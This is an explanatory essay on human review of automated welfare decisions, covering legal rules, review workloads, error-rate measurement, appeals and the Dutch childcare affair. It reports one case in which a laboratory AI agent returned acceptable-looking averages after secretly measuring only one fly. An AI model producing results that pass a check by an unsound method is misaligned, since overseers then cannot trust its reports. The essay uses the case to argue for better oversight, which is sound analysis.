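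The British law, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records. If Tammy Dobbs lived in Britain, that rule would let an agency fully automate a decision about her care only with her explicit consent, or if there was a substantial public interest and either a law allowed it or a contract made it necessary.

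The British safeguards apply only if a decision involves "no meaningful human involvement", so an agency can avoid owing them to claimants by involving a person meaningfully. The law leaves ministers to define "meaningful" in regulations, and the regulator's guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming in November, according to ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. Officials have two reasons to exaggerate human oversight, because it is legally useful to their agency and reassures the public.

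In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (M-25-21) requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight for "high-impact" uses of AI and, where appropriate, human review and a chance to appeal. It doesn't require that a person decide each case or that agencies notify everyone affected, although agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. It also doesn't bind the states, which run programmes like the one that cut Dobbs's hours. States must follow other rules, including the Supreme Court's 1970 ruling in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments.

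Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels by likely impact. The system can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. At those higher levels, the department must also publish a plain-language description of how the system works and supports the decision. Departments must also tell people how to challenge a decision.

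### Ten thousand decisions a month

If Kentucky made 10,000 benefit decisions a month while Arkansas's system was in the news for failing, reviewing every decision for 15 minutes would take caseworkers 2,500 hours a month. Reviewing only the 5% that a rule flags would take 125 hours. Assuming one person can do about 125 hours of casework a month, Kentucky would need 20 reviewers to check every decision, or one to check only the flagged cases.

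Kentucky could call both arrangements human oversight, but only reviewing every case resembles what participants in Study 5 read about, and only if the caseworkers really make the decision. The laws treat the two arrangements differently, though some would allow either. The table is based on the assumption that similar rules applied to Kentucky.

| Rules | A person decides all 10,000 cases | A person decides the 500 flagged cases |
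|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Allowed without the special safeguards for automated decisions | The other 9,500 decisions need an exception, safeguards and notice |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Allowed if officials can override and stop the system | Possibly allowed on the same condition |
| UK GDPR | Allowed without the safeguards, if the involvement is meaningful | The other 9,500 people can ask for human intervention and contest the result |
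| US federal memorandum | Allowed | Possibly allowed, with human review on appeal where appropriate |
| Canadian directive, higher levels | Allowed | Not allowed |

Under the AI Act, Kentucky would have to tell all 10,000 people about the system in both cases, and it could use the same wording in both notices.

How much each arrangement protects claimants depends on how many wrong results reach a reviewer and how many of those she corrects. In this invented example, the algorithm gets 800 of the 10,000 results wrong, and reviewers correct half the wrong results they see, which is roughly the share of wrong marks that the Greek teachers corrected. The flagging rule picks up a quarter of the wrong results. The table also includes a plan in which caseworkers review all 2,000 cuts and refusals, which include 500 of the 800 wrong results.

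| Cases reviewed | Hours a month | Wrong results seen | Corrected | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2,500 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| All 2,000 cuts and refusals | 500 | 500 | 250 | 550 |
| 500 flagged cases | 125 | 200 | 100 | 700 |
| 500 cases chosen at random | 125 | 40 | 20 | 780 |

Flagging corrects 0.8 errors an hour, five times as many as reviewing everything, so an understaffed agency has good reason to choose it. But it leaves seven errors in eight uncorrected. An agency that advertises it as human oversight, without further explanation, is promising most claimants a check they won't get.

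Kentucky might instead spread its 125 hours over all 10,000 cases so it could truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. That would sound much more like Study 5, but reviewers would have only 45 seconds per case, hardly enough time to open the medical file, let alone notice that the formula had ignored a diagnosis.

Having a person decide every proposed cut and refusal is a reasonable compromise, since it takes a fifth of the time of full review. Dobbs would have had a review, and so would Ethel Jacobs, whose cut was too small for the 12-hour flagging rule imagined earlier. It wouldn't help a new applicant whose first award was too low, so some first awards would need checking as well.

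The American Social Security Administration has long used an algorithm in a way that poses less risk to claimants. Its Quick Disability Determination programme identifies claims that are very likely to succeed and moves them up the queue for a person to review, according to the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank. A mistake therefore mostly affects how long someone waits. Experts consider the programme one of the more successful government uses of the technology, although it favours people with common conditions over those with complex ones.

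### What a reviewer needs

Giving reviewers 15 minutes doesn't help if they can't understand or change the result. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, identifies four components of effective oversight. A reviewer needs *knowledge* of what the system can and can't do, sufficient *observation* of what it is doing, meaningful *control* over it, and the ability to *intervene* in time when it fails. Passi and Singh argue that intervention depends on the other three, but that developers tend to provide buttons for intervening and neglect knowledge and observation.

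They studied AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence, in a computational biology laboratory. Benefit formulas are usually much simpler, but the same gaps can appear. In Arkansas, a nurse who knew that Dobbs's condition had not improved had some of the relevant knowledge, but she couldn't see which answers had produced 32 hours and had no control over the result.

A reviewer may need to see more than the final figure. In one laboratory example, researchers asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies when a light was on and when it was off. The agent returned figures within the permitted margin of error. The researchers discovered only by examining its steps that it had measured a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the group's average. A care formula could similarly give one claimant the right hours for the wrong reason, and a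 reviewer who looked only at the total would approve a method that could fail the next claimant.

Showing the reviewer everything isn't practical either. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about where American presidents were born. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, twice the time Kentucky's caseworkers have for a whole case. Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs that could reveal a serious failure in time to act. For a care formula, these might be the diagnoses it counted, the answers that changed since the last assessment, and how each change affected the hours of care.

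Nevada is a harder test because its system drafts the decision itself. The Roosevelt Institute describes a tool under development for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. The tool transcribes the hearing, summarises the evidence and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A staff member then approves or overrides the recommendation, so a person formally makes the final decision, as in Study 5.

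One Nevada official called the tool "somewhat of a training tool as well", because it can find laws that the reviewer didn't know about. A reviewer who learns the law from the tool will struggle to notice when it is wrong. Legal experts warn that a tool meant to speed up decisions can make reviewers feel rushed. If a reviewer hastily approves a wrong recommendation, it is unclear whether anyone can legally overturn the decision.

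Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who may stop a system, require a rerun, or dispute a result before anyone relies on it. They also want this work to count as part of the job, with its own time and staff. A caseworker may have the formal power to override a figure but avoid using it if each override means an extra form and a conversation with her manager. An agency could reduce that pressure by asking reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, at least in a sample of cases.

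They also recommend that organisations insist on access to records and independent assessment before they adopt a system. Lawyers discovered the missing diabetes code in Arkansas only during litigation. Idaho built its own formula but, according to the Roosevelt Institute, initially refused to explain it, calling it a trade secret. Audit rights would have given reviewers and claimants a chance to find the mistakes sooner, though they would not have made either formula fair.

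### Publishing results that mean something

An agency could publish how often reviewers override the algorithm as evidence that its oversight works, but the override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Here are two invented agencies that each make 10,000 decisions and override 400 of them.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before review | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrong results corrected | 375 | 200 |
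| Correct results spoiled | 25 | 200 |
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong results after review | 150 | 2,000 |

Agency A's reviewers remove 70% of the errors, while Agency B's claimants would do just as well without any review. To tell the two agencies apart, the public also needs to know how many final decisions are wrong.

The agency could measure the error rate by having a separate team decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the algorithm's result. If the team found an error rate of 8% in a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 12%. The sample has to include cases that nobody reviewed, because when staff review only flagged cases, most of the remaining errors are in the unflagged ones.

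Planting files with known mistakes among the real ones would measure how well reviewers catch errors. If they catch half of 100 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between 40 and 60%. Reviewing these files takes only 25 hours at 15 minutes each. The planted files might also keep reviewers alert as the system improves, since Passi and Singh warn that people tend to become complacent about systems that work correctly most of the time. The planted mistakes need to resemble real ones, or the test will measure only whether reviewers notice obvious ones.

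It is uncertain whether these figures would reassure people. The British respondents who compared visa and parking systems cared more about accuracy than about officials' involvement, so publishing a low error rate might reassure people more than the oversight label does. A high rate would presumably put people off, which may be why agencies don't volunteer it. But if an agency finds that 20% of its decisions are wrong, correcting them is more urgent than protecting its reputation.

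### Appeals

The right to appeal also mattered more to those respondents, so an agency with few staff might reassure people more by improving its appeals process than by adding a quick check to every case.

Good appeals take a lot of work. If 2% of Kentucky's claimants appealed and each case took two hours, the appeals would take 400 hours a month, more than three times as long as reviewing the flagged cases. Some of the people who need help most, such as a 90-year-old with advanced dementia, are unlikely to appeal unless somebody does it for them.

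The Arkansas and Idaho cases show why the official who hears an appeal has to be able to question the formula, not just check that staff entered the answers correctly. If an appeal uncovers a fault in the formula, the agency should search for everyone else affected by the fault. Claimants should keep their previous benefits while their appeals are pending, because a disabled person who wins after six months still can't recover six months of missed care.

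If a person reviews a case only when the claimant complains, oversight depends on claimants being suspicious enough to complain. A letter that stresses human oversight might discourage appeals that would have revealed an error, by persuading claimants that somebody has already checked the figure. Nobody appears to have tested this, but agencies that rely on appeals should be especially careful about using the term "human oversight".

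### What to tell people after a failure elsewhere

When the failure of Arkansas's system is in the news, Kentucky could remind people that a person makes the final decision, or explain how its own system differs. Longoni and colleagues found in experiments that both kinds of information lowered people's expectations of error, but they did not compare the two directly.

The explanation gives people better reasons to adjust their trust if it does more than name a different contractor. Kentucky would have to find out what went wrong in Arkansas and check for the same fault in its own questionnaire, code, data and rules. If it found the fault, it would have to announce that and fix it.

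The oversight label is easier for the Kentucky agency to use than an explanation of how its system differs from the one in Arkansas, because the agency doesn't have to know anything about the Arkansas system. The label also applies to later failures, while the explanation covers only one. But if the failed system had human reviewers too, the agency also has to explain what its own reviewers do differently.

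Both messages may also work less well outside the laboratory. The experiments presented the information about contractors and human decision-makers as fact. Real claimants might not believe the same information from an agency that wants to look good.

Independent confirmation would help, but agencies are not always willing to provide the information. In *The Machinery of Government*, Huyskes studied automation in Italian public services after an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools made widespread errors. Only 14 of the 35 people she approached agreed to be interviewed, even though she had contacts from years of working on the subject. She writes that the teacher case did not lead to greater openness about other government algorithms. If a researcher has this much trouble finding out how these systems work, an ordinary claimant is unlikely to be able to judge whether the system handling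 her claim resembles the one in the news.

A useful notice from Kentucky could be short: "Arkansas's software left out diabetes. We checked ours for the same mistake and did not find it. A caseworker decides every proposed cut before it takes effect, and last year our caseworkers changed nine in every hundred. If you think your hours are wrong, you can ask for a hearing and keep your current hours until it is over." Every sentence would have to be true, and a journalist could check most of them.

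### When the system that fails had human reviewers

The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows that a system can fail even when people are involved at every stage. Tax employees examined every application that the algorithm flagged, so the tax authority could truthfully have said that an official had looked at the file of every family that came under suspicion.

Those officials lacked two of the components that Passi and Singh consider necessary. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they received no information about why the algorithm had given an application a high risk score. They therefore knew little about how the system worked and couldn't see the reasons for its scores. An official who sees only that a file is high-risk may search it for something wrong and find a mistake, since most long forms contain one.

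The algorithm was also only part of the problem. Officials applied the law so strictly that a small paperwork error could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month. Better reviewers might have cleared more families, but they would still have had to apply the same rule to anyone who had made a small error.

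People who blamed the algorithm for the affair might trust other algorithms less, while those who blamed the officials might trust the tax authority less but have no new concerns about software elsewhere. Others might have concluded that human review doesn't protect anyone, in which case the next agency to promise it would gain little trust from them.

No published research appears to have tested whether such a failure discredits oversight itself. The closest evidence is that Dutch civil servants were wary of an algorithm's scores soon after the affair, but nobody asked them whether a human reviewer would make them trust an algorithm more. The six-group experiment proposed earlier could test this if some participants read an account of the affair that mentioned the tax employees and others read one that didn't.

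If such failures do discredit human oversight in general, an agency that advertises a 45-second check as human oversight can damage trust in other agencies. The claim may reassure people at first, but if the system fails, they may also stop believing an agency that gives its caseworkers enough time. Because other agencies bear some of the harm, each agency has too little reason to use the label carefully, which is an argument for regulators to define it.

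### Reassurance and protection

The best argument for using the label is that fear of errors can keep people from claiming benefits they need. When asked to imagine applying elsewhere, participants who had read about a failed algorithm were more reluctant to do so. A parent who avoids a sound system because of a scandal in another state needlessly loses money, and she cannot appeal because she never applied. Telling her that a caseworker decides her claim helps her if it persuades her to apply.

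This argument is much stronger for some benefits than for others. In Arkansas, the formula gave Dobbs too few hours, but 32 hours of care were still far better than none. When the worst likely error is an award that is too small, an eligible person usually gains by applying, even if the system works poorly. Reassuring such a person is then mostly harmless, although they may still need help to get the full amount.

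In Michigan's unemployment system and the Dutch childcare scheme, applying could leave an innocent person much worse off. Suppose a benefit is worth $3,000, but the agency might wrongly demand $30,000 from someone who claims it. Applying is worthwhile on average only if the chance of such a demand is below 10%. A family that believes the chance is 20% when it is really 1% loses out by staying away, and accurate reassurance would help. But if the chance really is 20%, the family is right to hesitate, and a label that persuades them to apply could ruin them financially.

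An agency should be most cautious about promising human oversight when its decisions can lead to debts or accusations. Before making that promise, it should have evidence from planted test files or repeated decisions that its reviewers catch serious errors. Without that evidence, it is safer not to promise oversight, even though some people who would have been treated fairly will stay away.

If Kentucky has only 125 hours for review, it can still tell people which cases a caseworker sees, which ones the algorithm decides alone, and how to get a person to look at theirs. Study 5 gives no reason to expect this notice to reassure people as much as a promise that a person makes the final decision. But the other 9,500 claimants, whose cases no caseworker sees, would learn that they need to check the result themselves.
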